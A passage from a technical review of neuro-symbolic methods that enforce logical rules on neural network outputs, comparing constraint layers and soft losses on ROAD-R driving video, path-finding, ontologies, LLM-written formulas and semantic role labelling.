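*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction with a layer that accepts any set of propositional rules and applies several inference rules to the outputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parts of CCN+ as a requirement layer on top of the network and a version of cross-entropy adapted to that layer.

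A layer for arbitrary clauses can work in four steps:

1. Put the labels in a fixed order.
2. Before training, go backwards from the last label. Collect the clauses that limit it, and combine them to find what the earlier labels must satisfy for it to have an allowed value.
3. When the network runs, go forwards through the labels and clip each score to the range its clauses allow, given the scores already fixed.
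4. During training, compute the loss on the clipped scores.

For Packo's mislabelled cyclist, discussed above under repair, the network gave "cyclist" 0.79, "pedestrian" 0.56 and "push object" 0.52. Only pedestrians push objects, and nothing is both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

Let the order be push object, cyclist, pedestrian. The pedestrian score must be at least the push-object score and at most 1 minus the cyclist score. If push object and cyclist were both high, no pedestrian score would fit. Combining the two clauses gives a third, "not push object or not cyclist", which limits cyclist to 1 minus push object. (ROAD-R's list leaves out rules that follow from others, so a layer has to derive them again.)

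The layer then runs forwards, leaving "push object" at 0.52 and lowering "cyclist" from 0.79 to 0.48. "Pedestrian" has to be exactly 0.52, so it drops from 0.56. The output obeys both rules but wrongly describes a pedestrian pushing something. Processing the labels in a different order gives a different output.

| Order of labels | Push object | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Prediction at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
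| No layer | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.56 | all three (breaks a rule) |
| Push object, cyclist, pedestrian | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | pedestrian pushing an object (wrong) |
| Pedestrian, cyclist, push object | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 | pedestrian pushing an object (wrong) |
| Cyclist, pedestrian, push object | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.21 | cyclist (right) |

Of the six possible orders, only the two that start with "cyclist" give the right answer. But on a frame with a real pedestrian and a mistaken cyclist score of 0.6, putting "cyclist" first would delete the correct "pedestrian" label. A fixed order gives the same label priority on every frame, whereas a MaxSAT solver with confidence-based penalties chooses labels using each box's scores.

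Training can make up for some of this. In the push-object-first order, all three outputs depend only on the push-object score, so the slope of plain cross-entropy for that score is 3/0.48, or 6.25, compared with 2.08 without the layer. Training therefore corrects the early label three times as strongly, because an error in it carries over to the other two. Plain cross-entropy can also push a score in the wrong direction, as in the trout example. If the box contains a car, the network gives pedestrian 0.4 and cyclist 0.8, and pedestrian comes first, the layer cuts cyclist to 0.6. The total slope for pedestrian is then 1/0.6 − 1/0.4, or −0.83, so training raises the pedestrian score on a car. Exclusion rules therefore need an adapted loss as much as hierarchies do.

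Whether the output satisfies the rules again depends on the threshold. In the last row of the table, cyclist at 0.79 and pedestrian at 0.21 are compatible at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.2 both labels pass and the box breaks the rule. Above 0.5, a box can break rules that require a label, since every agent may score below the threshold. When negation is defined as 1 minus the score, such a layer guarantees all the rules together only at a threshold of 0.5.

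### Accuracy and violations on ROAD-R

In *PiShield*, Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) turned these layers into a package for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. A developer supplies the number of outputs and a file with one rule per line. The layer can take part in training or only correct outputs afterwards. For ROAD-R, the paper quotes an aggregate result from the CCN+ experiments, in which f-mAP rose from 28.8 to 30.3 when the layer took part in training.

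The next table compares that gain with the results of the original experiments by Giunchiglia and colleagues, averaged over their six detectors. The soft loss uses Łukasiewicz logic.

| Method | Mean f-mAP without rules | Mean f-mAP with rules | Change | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 29.57 | – | – | more than 90% |
| Soft loss | 29.57 | 30.25 | +0.7 | no significant reduction |
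| Repair, fewest changes | 29.57 | 29.30 | −0.3 | none at the repair threshold |
| Repair, reliability × confidence | 29.57 | 29.64 | +0.1 | none at the repair threshold |
| Soft loss and repair | 29.57 | 30.35 | +0.8 | none at the repair threshold |
| Layer in training (PiShield) | 28.8 | 30.3 | +1.5 | none, by construction |

The trained layer has the largest gain, about twice that of a soft loss with repair. But its baseline is lower, so the setup must have differed in some way, and the final scores are almost the same. The ranking in the table is plausible, but it compares results from different experiments. There is also no figure for the PiShield layer used only after training, so there is no direct test of whether training with the layer helps or the layer simply corrects outputs better than the MaxSAT solver.

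An independent test of the older CCN gives some support. In *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025) retrained it on 11 non-video datasets and measured exact match. CCN beat the same network without the layer on nine of them, by up to 6.2 points (49.0% against 42.8% on an image dataset). Of the other two, every model scored zero on one, and CCN was 0.9 points worse on Yeast. Correcting a trained network's outputs to satisfy the rules cannot lower exact match when the true labels obey those rules, but training with the layer can, because it produces a different network.

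The plain networks broke rules on 10% to 20% of predictions in four of the datasets and almost never in the other seven. Buleshnyi and colleagues also tried a model that receives no rules but predicts the labels one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. It was more accurate than CCN on eight datasets, and its violation rate was at most 0.1% except on one dataset, where it was 3.6%. So a network can learn simple rules from examples if its design lets one label depend on another. But this violation rate was measured on familiar data, and nothing guarantees that it stays low when the inputs change. The order of labels mattered for this model too, changing its accuracy by one or two points in preliminary runs on a medical dataset.

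### Soft losses that fit in memory

Soft losses are still easier to add to an existing detector than constraint layers, provided they fit in a graphics card's memory. Stoian and colleagues' estimate of over 100 GiB is based on the size of the arrays that the direct method builds. With 55,000 candidate positions per frame, ten frames, 200 rules, 50 labels and four bytes per entry, one array takes about 20 GiB, and training needs five of them. On a card with 24 GiB, the direct method could handle at most 40 rules.

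The longest ROAD-R rule contains only 15 labels, so the lower-memory method keeps only a two-dimensional array with a row for each position and a column for each rule. This array takes about 0.4 GiB in the same example. Every entry starts at zero. The program then goes through the labels one at a time and updates only the columns for rules that contain the current label.

For example, a box might have car at 0.1, moving at 0.7 and stopped at 0.3, with the rules "if moving then car" (equivalent to "not moving or car") and "not moving or not stopped". Under the Gödel t-norm, an "or" has the value of its largest part. "Car" sets the first rule to 0.1. "Moving" contributes 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to both rules, so each is now 0.3. "Stopped" contributes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the second rule, which raises it to 0.7. The direct method gives the same final values, 0.3 and 0.7.

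The RCGRU results given earlier for 20% and 100% of the labels belong to a wider comparison.

| Share of labels | No penalty (f-mAP) | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | +1.85 | +1.75 | +0.04 |
| 20% | 26.81 | +3.95 | +2.32 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 31.56 | +1.15 | +2.51 | +0.10 |
| 75% | 33.57 | +0.82 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| 100% | 33.39 | −1.23 | +1.03 | −0.05 |

The penalty helped in 13 of 15 cases. With the Gödel version of the penalty, the detector trained on 20% of the labels came within a point of the plain detector trained on 50%. The pattern isn't smooth, though. The gains were larger at 20% than at 10%, and the plain detector did slightly better with 75% of the labels than with all of them, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

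When training used unlabelled frames from the beginning, alongside 10% of the labels, the Łukasiewicz score fell from 26.24 to 25.48 and the Gödel score hardly changed. Delaying both the penalty and the unlabelled frames, as in the product-loss result above, raised all three t-norms above their earlier scores, to between 26.75 and 27.24. No run tested a delayed penalty without unlabelled frames, so the delay itself may account for part of the improvement.

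Buleshnyi and colleagues had less success with a different penalty, which lowers the probability of forbidden outputs on unlabelled examples. On the medical dataset it added 5.4 points when half the training data was unlabelled. On another dataset, Genbase, it cut accuracy by 70.5 points when 90% was unlabelled. They conclude that constraints need enough labelled data to work. The delayed penalty on ROAD-R is consistent with this, because rules exclude some wrong answers, but a network that has seen few labels can satisfy them with other wrong answers.

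### The 2023 challenge

Training on few labels is a mild test of generalisation, and it was one of two tasks in a competition at NeurIPS 2023. According to NeurIPS's *ROAD-R 2023* (2023), entrants in the first task had to build the best detector they could from a subset of the annotations, with the rules available to help them use the remaining videos. The second task, described above, accepted only label sets that satisfy every rule.

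Neither task measured how often a detector broke the rules. Under ROAD-R's instructions, entries in the first task had to give a score for each of the 41 labels and were ranked by mean average precision, but they did not have to follow the rules. Entries in the second task were valid only if they broke no rules, so their violation rate was zero by definition.

### Other footage and other rules

CCN+, PiShield, the memory-efficient losses and the challenge all used ROAD-R, and none of these studies tested a detector on video from a different source. Newer work mostly hasn't either. Buleshnyi and colleagues name ROAD-R as a next step, but point out that separately trained detectors would put boxes in different places, which complicates any comparison. Giunchiglia (2026), in *Can Requirements Make Machine Learning Safer?*, again uses autonomous driving to argue that rules should shape what a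 model learns from the start.

On new footage, a correct layer would still return only allowed outputs at its threshold. Accuracy is less certain, and joint training could make it more fragile in one respect. If a network relies on the layer to infer "fish" from its outputs for particular species, it detects some fish only through those outputs. When new pictures show a species that was not in the training data, the species outputs may all stay low, which would keep "fish" low too. A network that had learned "fish" separately might still detect the fish. On the road, the same could happen with an unfamiliar vehicle whose broader labels depend on a more specific one. This is a prediction based on how the layer works, and it could be checked by training a detector on Oxford footage and testing it on footage from elsewhere.

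Changing the rules is harder with a jointly trained constraint layer than with MaxSAT repair, which lets a developer replace the list of rules and keep the detector. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz warn that in their design it makes no sense to change the layer without also changing how the network is trained. Some of the network's raw scores are meaningful only after the layer applies the old rules to them, so new traffic rules may require retraining.

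## Paths, label hierarchies and ontologies: what a guarantee costs in accuracy

On ROAD-R, soft losses and trained constraint layers were hard to compare because their figures came from different experiments. The comparison is cleaner on tasks with tighter rules, where several groups have used both kinds of method on the same networks with the same rules. In one such task, the network must choose map tiles that form a path, and a network that scores each tile separately often leaves gaps. All of these tests are in-distribution, with training and test examples from the same source, so they show how much accuracy is lost by guaranteeing the rules on familiar inputs. One study also enforced incorrect rules, which is the closest any of them comes to testing a shift.

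### The semantic loss

The soft losses on ROAD-R translate each clause with a t-norm. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) instead treat the network's outputs as independent probabilities and add up the probabilities of all the label combinations that satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

Suppose the rule is that a traffic light shows exactly one colour, and the network gives red 0.7, amber 0.2 and green 0.6.

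| Allowed combination | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224 | 0.57 |
| Amber only | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 | 0.06 |
| Green only | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 0.37 |
| Sum | 0.392 | 1 |

The semantic loss is −ln 0.392, or about 0.94. It would be zero if the network gave one colour a probability of 1 and the other two a probability of 0, even if that colour were wrong.

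Xu and colleagues prove that two formulas with the same meaning always have the same semantic loss. The ROAD-R loss lacks this property because it adds up the penalties for each clause, so a clause such as "not red or not green" counts twice if it is listed twice.

The semantic loss also measures how much a hard layer could still reduce cross-entropy, because the average loss exactly equals the reduction that Wang and colleagues derived for enforcing a true rule.

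Its weakness is that it assumes the outputs are independent. Suppose glare hides the light and the network can't distinguish red from green. Outputs of 0.5 for each would reflect that uncertainty, but they put a probability of 0.25 on "both" and 0.25 on "neither", which gives a loss of 0.69. The network can bring the loss close to zero only by pushing one colour's output close to 1 and the other's close to 0.

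That push towards certainty can help when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. With 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With every image labelled, it made almost no difference (99.34% without it and 99.36% with it). But penalising uncertain predictions, without using the rule, also raised accuracy to 96.3% with 100 labels, so most of the gain probably came from making the predictions more confident.

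### The semantic probabilistic layer

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turned the same calculation into a hard layer. Their layer computes the probability of an output y as

p(y) = q(y) · c(y) / Z.

Here q(y) is the probability the network gives to y, c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of q · c over all outputs. Invalid outputs therefore have probability zero. The last column of the table above shows the result when q treats the labels as independent.

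A large map has too many allowed outputs to list, so the layer first compiles the rule into a circuit, a graph of sums and products. For "not red or not green", one circuit is "red is off and green is either on or off, or red is on and green is off". If red has probability 0.7 and green 0.6, the circuit gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, the same value as a full list. This works because the alternatives in a sum never overlap and the factors in a product share no labels. To find the most probable allowed output, the layer takes the largest alternative at each sum instead of adding the alternatives. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the circuit, but some rules need very large circuits.

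The layer doesn't need the independence assumption. In one version, q is a mixture of several independent distributions. In another, the network sets weights directly on the rule's circuit. Either version can assign a probability of one half to red, one half to green, and zero to both together.

### Routes, rankings and hierarchies

Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with the semantic loss on three tasks. In the first, the network marks the shortest route between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its links removed. In the second, it receives a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and predicts how that person ranks four others. The prediction consists of 16 yes-or-no labels, and only 24 of their 65,536 combinations are valid rankings. In the third, it receives a 12-by-12 terrain map from the computer game Warcraft II and marks the lowest-weight path from one corner to the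 opposite one.

| Task | Method | Exact match (%) | Labels right (%) | Valid outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid route | No constraints | 5.6 | 85.9 | 7.0 |
| | Semantic loss | 28.5 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| | Semantic loss with entropy term | 30.1 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| | Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 | 88.5 | 100 |
| Sushi ranking | No constraints | 1.0 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| | Semantic loss | 15.0 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
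| | Semantic loss with entropy term | 18.2 | 71.5 | 96.0 |
| | Semantic probabilistic layer | 20.8 | 72.4 | 100 |
| Warcraft path | No constraints | 55.0 | 97.7 | 56.9 |
| | Semantic loss | 59.4 | 97.7 | 61.2 |
| | Semantic probabilistic layer | 78.2 | 96.3 | 100 |

The soft loss works far better on the grid and the rankings than the t-norm losses did on ROAD-R. But on the Warcraft maps it raised the share of valid paths by only about four percentage points.

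The layer has the highest exact match on every task, but its share of correct individual labels is 3.4 points lower than the plain network's on sushi and 1.4 points lower on Warcraft. This fits the earlier result that exact match and per-label scores favour different predictions. The semantic loss lowered the per-label score on sushi just as much, without guaranteeing that the constraints hold.

The layer also makes mistakes harder to detect, which none of these scores measures. Of the plain network's Warcraft outputs, 56.9% were valid and 55.0% were exactly right, so a simple check for gaps would have caught almost all of its mistakes. With the layer, 21.8% of outputs were valid paths that differed from the correct one, which no rule check can catch. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the total weight of these paths is nearly as low as that of the best one, so the mistakes are mild here.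 They could be much worse in a task where a valid but wrong answer does harm.

For label hierarchies, Ahmed and colleagues compared their probabilistic layer with Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's layer, which gives the same guarantee. They didn't test the semantic loss. Across 12 datasets, mostly about genes, the probabilistic layer's exact match was clearly higher on 11 and about the same on the other. The largest gain was on microscope images of algae, from 48.2% to 58.7%. The probabilistic layer's per-label score was lower on 11 of the 12, by at most 0.9 points. Two layers with the same guarantee can therefore differ by ten points in exact match, so accuracy depends on the layer's design as well as the guarantee.

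The layer's gains over the semantic loss may also come partly from its design, because it can learn which labels go together, while the networks trained with the semantic loss predicted each label independently.

### CASPER and larger maps

CASPER, Konathala and colleagues' layer that corrects one variable at a time, helps separate these explanations because it does not add a richer model of the labels.

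If the network's most probable value for a variable is allowed, CASPER changes nothing. Suppose a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. CASPER picks the most probable allowed value, which is yellow, and finds every other value that is at least as probable, which here is only the colour at 0.5. It averages the two probabilities, then separates them by a tiny margin so that yellow is higher. With a margin of 0.01, yellow gets 0.405 and the colour that had 0.5 gets 0.395, while the third colour stays at 0.2.

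Before training, CASPER combines the clauses using the same backward pass as the layer for arbitrary clauses on ROAD-R. Konathala and colleagues prove that the final prediction is the same as if the layer had taken the most probable allowed value at each step. This is a greedy search, so it can miss the most probable valid output overall.

Once averaging leaves yellow and its rival with nearly equal values, the task loss can no longer push the network's two original scores apart during training. Konathala and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the distance between the scores before and after the correction. The penalty raised the share of cheapest paths by about one percentage point.

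They tested CASPER on Warcraft maps of two sizes and stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example.

| Method | 12×12: cheapest path (%) | 12×12: valid (%) | 30×30: cheapest path (%) | 30×30: valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 59.7 | 62.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSoftLog (approximate) | 65.1 | 68.3 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| CTSketch (approximate) | 60.4 | 62.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
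| CCN+ | 74.2 | 100 | too slow | too slow |
| CASPER, removed after training | 57.8 | 60.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| CASPER, added after training | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 | 100 |
| CASPER throughout | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 | 100 |

On the small maps, adding CASPER to a finished network raised the share of minimum-weight paths from 59.7% to 78.3%, and training with the layer as well added only 0.4 points. A network trained with CASPER but used without it did slightly worse than one that never had it. Nearly all of the gain on this task therefore comes from enforcing the rule when the network is in use. This makes it less likely that a richer model of the labels explains the Warcraft result of Ahmed and colleagues' layer. A developer can also keep the plain network and record every output that CASPER changes, which restores the warning that a hard layer otherwise hides.

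The semantic probabilistic layer timed out even on the 12-by-12 maps, although Ahmed and colleagues had run it on maps of that size. This is probably because Konathala and colleagues encode a path differently, as a sequence of steps. As a result, there is no direct comparison between the two layers on Warcraft.

A guarantee makes a weak network's outputs usable without making the network much better at the task. On the 30-by-30 maps, every path from CASPER was valid, compared with about 6% for the approximate methods that finished, but only 12.1% of CASPER's paths were minimum-cost paths.

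Approximate methods are sometimes more accurate. DeepSoftLog correctly added 28.0% of pairs of 100-digit numbers given as images of digits, compared with 13.8% for CASPER. DeepSoftLog did better because it uses a digit-by-digit carrying procedure that people designed for addition, but it timed out on 256-digit numbers.

On Sudoku, CASPER corrects a network that fills in boards whose given digits are handwritten images. It solved 66.0% of boards, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch, the better of the two approximate methods. In the full system, another network then blanks out doubtful cells and a logic solver completes the board. This narrows the gap, with CASPER at 84.7% and CTSketch at 81.0%, because the solver repairs many of the errors that CASPER would have prevented.

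The Sudoku guarantee is also narrower than the one for paths. CASPER handled the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes one group at a time, but the proof covers only rules that the layer compiles together. Correcting a column can therefore put a duplicate back into a row. The Sudoku results give the share of boards solved, not the share that obey all 27 rules.

### Ontologies

An ontology is a formal description of the classes and relations in a subject, with rules about how they combine. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) gives an example from music, in which artists can sign to record labels but only an artist can influence an artist. The paper compiles such rules into a circuit and uses it for both the semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer.

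They generated an ontology with ten classes and five relations, and sampled 100 individuals from its circuit. Each input is a noisy version of the correct labels for a pair of individuals, and the network has to recover the class of each and the relations between them. They trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 500 others, with four kinds of noise. The soft loss in this table has a weight of 0.01, the largest of the three they tried.

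| Noise | No constraints: exact match (%) | No constraints: valid (%) | Semantic loss: exact match (%) | Semantic loss: valid (%) | Layer: exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 13.4 | 29.1 | 13.2 | 99.3 | 21.9 |
| Random diagonal | 30.6 | 30.7 | 30.6 | 98.5 | 50.0 |
| Wishart | 6.1 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 100 | 25.6 |
| Inverse Wishart | 16.4 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 99.8 | 29.1 |

The layer's outputs are always valid, and its exact-match score is the highest throughout. The soft loss appears to remove nearly all violations while barely reducing accuracy, which would make the guarantee seem nearly unnecessary.

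That part of the result is doubtful. The true labels come from the ontology's own circuit, so they always obey its rules, which means any exact match must be valid. Yet in the last two rows, the plain network has more exact matches than valid outputs. The two figures can't come from the same predictions, so the baseline for the soft loss's improvement is unreliable. It is also surprising that a weight of 0.0001, the smallest they tried, had almost the same effect on validity.

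A second experiment by Lazzari and colleagues suggests the opposite. They supplied the correct classes and left only the relations to predict. The plain network's outputs were valid 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the noise, and the semantic loss changed this by less than one percentage point at every weight. The layer still gave only valid outputs. It had the best exact match on three datasets and was slightly behind the plain network on the fourth, at 46.2% against 46.9%.

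### Eighteen tasks with correct rules

In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer on 18 tasks, including Sudoku, sushi, Warcraft and ROAD-R, and measured accuracy by F1. They mainly studied rules written by language models, but also reported results with the correct rules.

On 13 of the 18 tasks, the two methods scored within 0.03 of each other. The layer was well ahead on three, including sushi (0.29 against 0.18) and Warcraft (0.87 against 0.77). The soft loss was ahead on Sudoku, where scores varied a lot between runs, and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes (0.53 against 0.35). The plain network scored 0.52 on CIFAR-100, which makes it the clearest case of a guarantee greatly reducing accuracy. But even with the soft loss, 30% of the CIFAR-100 outputs broke a rule.

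The soft loss reduced violations on most tasks where the plain network had many, but by different amounts. The share of valid outputs rose from 6% to 88% on sushi but only from 11% to 23% on Sudoku. On ROAD-R it rose from 65% to 81%, whereas Giunchiglia and colleagues' t-norm losses had no significant effect. Bortolotti and colleagues treat ROAD-R as a classification task, which would help explain the difference if it means their network doesn't have to score the tens of thousands of mostly empty positions that a detector does.

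### When the formula is wrong

Bortolotti and colleagues then gave descriptions of the rules to three openly available language models and enforced the formulas the models wrote. Most of the usable formulas were exactly right when the descriptions were detailed, but only about half were when the descriptions were shorter.

A formula can be too strict and forbid some valid outputs, too loose and allow some invalid ones, or both. The next table gives F1 with the correct formula, then with the wrong one. "Valid" always means that an output obeys the correct rules.

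| Task | Error in the formula | Layer: F1 | Soft loss: F1 | Valid, no rule (%) | Valid, layer with wrong rule (%) | Valid, soft loss with wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kand-logic-2 | Too strict (keeps 2% of valid outputs) | 0.81 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 66 | 100 | 35 |
| Chx | Too strict (keeps 94%) | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.57 → 0.36 | 91 | 100 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 0.87 → 0.32 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 94 | 100 | 73 |
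| ROAD-R | Both | 0.31 → 0.03 | 0.28 → 0.25 | 65 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Too loose (allows 19 times too many) | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 94 | 100 | 96 |

When the formula is too strict, the layer loses a lot of accuracy because it can never return a correct answer that the formula forbids. Its outputs remain valid, because the correct formula also allows everything the strict one allows. The soft loss preserves more accuracy, because the true labels in the training data counteract the wrong rule, but the trained network can end up matching neither the labels nor the rule. On Kand-logic-2, a visual logic task, only 35% of outputs were valid when the soft loss used the strict formula, compared with 66% for a network with no rule.

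The number of valid outputs that a formula forbids poorly predicts how much accuracy is lost. On Chx, the formula excluded only 6% of valid outputs but halved the layer's F1, presumably because those outputs were common in the data.

A guarantee that a layer will satisfy its formula is of little use when the formula both allows outputs it should forbid and forbids outputs it should allow. In the ROAD-R row, the layer followed such a formula exactly, and every one of its predictions broke the correct rules.

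Loose formulas did little harm to either method. Looseness probably didn't cause the fall from 0.87 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10, since exactly correct formulas written by the language models also scored 0.80 or 0.81. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that a network learns from examples to avoid the invalid outputs that a loose formula allows, but they say this only of in-distribution data. Under a shift, the layer would still enforce its formula, but nothing would enforce the constraints it leaves out. A missing clause that had no visible effect in testing could therefore start to matter in use, though nobody has tested this on these tasks.

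The way a formula is written can affect the layer's performance even when the formula is correct. On Sudoku, the language models wrote five formulas equivalent to the correct one. Across these, F1 ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 with the layer, but only from 0.82 to 0.89 with the semantic loss. This is probably because this version of the layer puts trainable weights on the circuit, so writing the same formula differently can produce a different model. The semantic loss uses only the circuit's total, which is the same for all equivalent formulas.

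### Satisfying a rule by making its premise false

A soft loss can also go wrong when the rule is correct. "If P then Q" holds whenever P is false, so a network can lower the loss by no longer predicting P.

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the labels from every 6 in a training set of handwritten digits and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Ideally, the network would recognise a 9 in each upside-down 6 and learn from that what a 6 looks like. With an existing soft loss called DL2, it instead learned not to classify any upside-down image as a 9, including the real 6s.

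The slopes of the loss explain why. Suppose the network gives 0.5 to P, "the turned image is a 9", and 0.01 to Q, "the image is a 6", because it has never seen a labelled 6. Under the product t-norm, the loss is P × (1 − Q), or 0.495. Its slope is 0.99 for P and −0.5 for Q, so training pushes P down about twice as hard as it pushes Q up. As P falls, the push on Q weakens. The semantic loss has the same ratio of slopes. The Gödel loss is worse because at these values it pushes only on P.

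Li and colleagues address this by giving "not P" and "Q" separate penalties and using a weighted average of the two as the loss. The weights sum to 1, and training adjusts them along with the network. While both weights are above zero, training keeps moving the network toward satisfying Q, even if making P false would be easier. The method also sets the rule's overall strength automatically from the average remaining penalty, so the rule counts for more as violations become smaller.

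In the digit experiment, the weights for the 6s gradually converged as Li and colleagues intended, and the network learned to recognise 6s. Its accuracy reached 98.8%, about the same as that of a network trained with all the labels. Li and colleagues also report better accuracy and fewer constraint violations than with earlier losses on several other tasks.

Hard layers can also satisfy a rule by removing its premise. Given "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist", a layer can comply by deleting the label "crossing". For rules of this form, a shift that keeps the network from detecting the premise can even lower the violation rate, as with the car that obeys its rule about pedestrians because the network missed a pedestrian.

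## Semantic role labelling moved from newspapers to other kinds of text

The comparisons above all used test data from the same source as the training data. Semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, has had a standard test of distribution shift since 2005. Researchers train systems on newspaper articles and test them on both fiction and other newspaper text. They have applied the task's constraints with a soft loss, with a method that repairs some violations, and with exact search. Tests on unfamiliar text measured violation rates for the first two methods, but only accuracy for exact search.

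### The task and its rules

In "The bank lent the firm money in March", the verb "lent" has a lender, a recipient, a thing lent and a time. PropBank, the annotation scheme behind most of this work, gives each verb a set of numbered core roles. ARG0 usually marks whoever acts, ARG1 marks what the action affects, and ARG2 often marks a recipient. Labels for time, place and manner can go with any verb. A network typically tags every word, using B-ARG0 for the first word of the ARG0 phrase, I-ARG0 for the rest, and O for words outside every phrase.

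The human labels occasionally break some of the task's rules. *Structured Tuning for Semantic Role Labeling* (Li, Palmer and colleagues, 2020) and *Deep Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2017) report counts of these exceptions in the newspaper development data.

| Rule | Example of a violation | How often the human labels break it |
|---|---|---|
| A verb has at most one of each core role | Two ARG1 phrases for "lent" | 0.4% of verbs |
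| A verb has only the core roles that PropBank lists for it | An ARG4 for a verb that has no ARG4 | 2.3% of verbs |
| Every argument is a phrase in the sentence's parse tree | "money in" as an argument | 1.3% of arguments |

An exact layer for any of these rules would therefore make a few correct answers impossible, and could lower exact match in those cases.

The 2005 benchmark has about 91,000 training verbs from the Wall Street Journal. Its two test sets contain 5,267 verbs from the same newspaper and 804 from fiction in the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961. The usual measure of task accuracy is F1, which counts an argument as correct only if both its words and its role are right. The best system of He and colleagues scored 84.6 on the newspaper test and 73.6 on Brown. The gap has narrowed but persists. On a 2009 version of the benchmark, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored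 91.9 and 86.1 in Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*

### A soft loss tested on both kinds of text

Li, Palmer and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They trained it on the role labels for 30 passes through the data, then for five more with penalties for breaking three rules. These were the first two rules in the table and a third, that arguments of different verbs must not partly overlap. The plain network also had a second round of training, but without the penalties. Neither network enforced these rules when making predictions.

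Their penalty for duplicate roles combines the product and Gödel t-norms. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 of starting an ARG1 phrase. The penalty for the first word is ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56, where 0.4 is the probability that the second word does not start one. The penalty for the second word is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. Both penalties reach zero once the two probabilities sum to 1 or less. But each word has dozens of possible tags, so "starts an ARG1" can be the most probable tag for two words at only 0.4 each. The network can then predict two ARG1 phrases without any penalty.

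The violation rate in the next table is the share of verbs with a duplicate core role.

| Training data | Network | F1, newspaper | F1, Brown | Violation rate, newspaper (%) | Violation rate, Brown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Plain | 72.65 | 64.45 | 13.35 | 12.94 |
| 3% | Soft loss | 73.36 | 64.97 | 7.46 | 5.47 |
| 100% | Plain | 87.85 | 78.64 | 1.71 | 3.36 |
| 100% | Soft loss | 88.03 | 79.80 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

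The soft loss cut violations by roughly half on newspaper text and by more than half on Brown, so its effect carried over to text the network had not trained on. This is much better than the t-norm losses did on ROAD-R.

Its effect on accuracy was small. The largest gain, 1.2 points on Brown with the full training data, is probably overstated, because the plain network's precision and recall there were 79.38 and 78.92, which give an F1 of about 79.15, not the published 78.64. The gain would then be about 0.65 points, close to the gains with 3% of the data.

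### Why violations rose in one case and not the other

With 3% of the training data, the shift to Brown lowered the plain network's F1 by eight points but left its violation rate about the same. With all the data, F1 fell by about nine points and the violation rate doubled.

Accuracy can fall without more violations because most mistakes in this task break no rule. In "Sumitomo financed the acquisition from Sears", He and colleagues' network attached "from Sears" to "financed" as an ARG2, when it belongs with "acquisition", but every role was still unique. Giving a phrase the wrong role or the wrong boundaries need not create a duplicate either. In their breakdown of errors, correcting the roles of phrases the network had found removed 29% of the errors, and correcting where phrases began or ended removed another 18%.

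The plain network with 3% of the data predicted 1.06 arguments for each true one on newspaper text and 1.08 on Brown (recall divided by precision), so it did not avoid duplicates on Brown by predicting fewer arguments. With the soft loss, the ratio is 1.02 on both, so the penalty did remove some duplicates by making the network predict less. Sentence length may have mattered more, because Brown sentences average about 17 words and newspaper sentences about 23, which leaves fewer places in Brown for a second phrase with the same role.

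The amount of training probably explains the rest. A network that has seen about 1,100 sentences has barely learned the rule, so it often breaks the rule on all kinds of text. A network trained on the full data has learned to keep the rule on newspaper sentences, but what it learned only partly transfers to other text. Li, Palmer and colleagues similarly conjecture that networks learn constraints mostly by memorising, so how well they generalise depends on the size of the training set.

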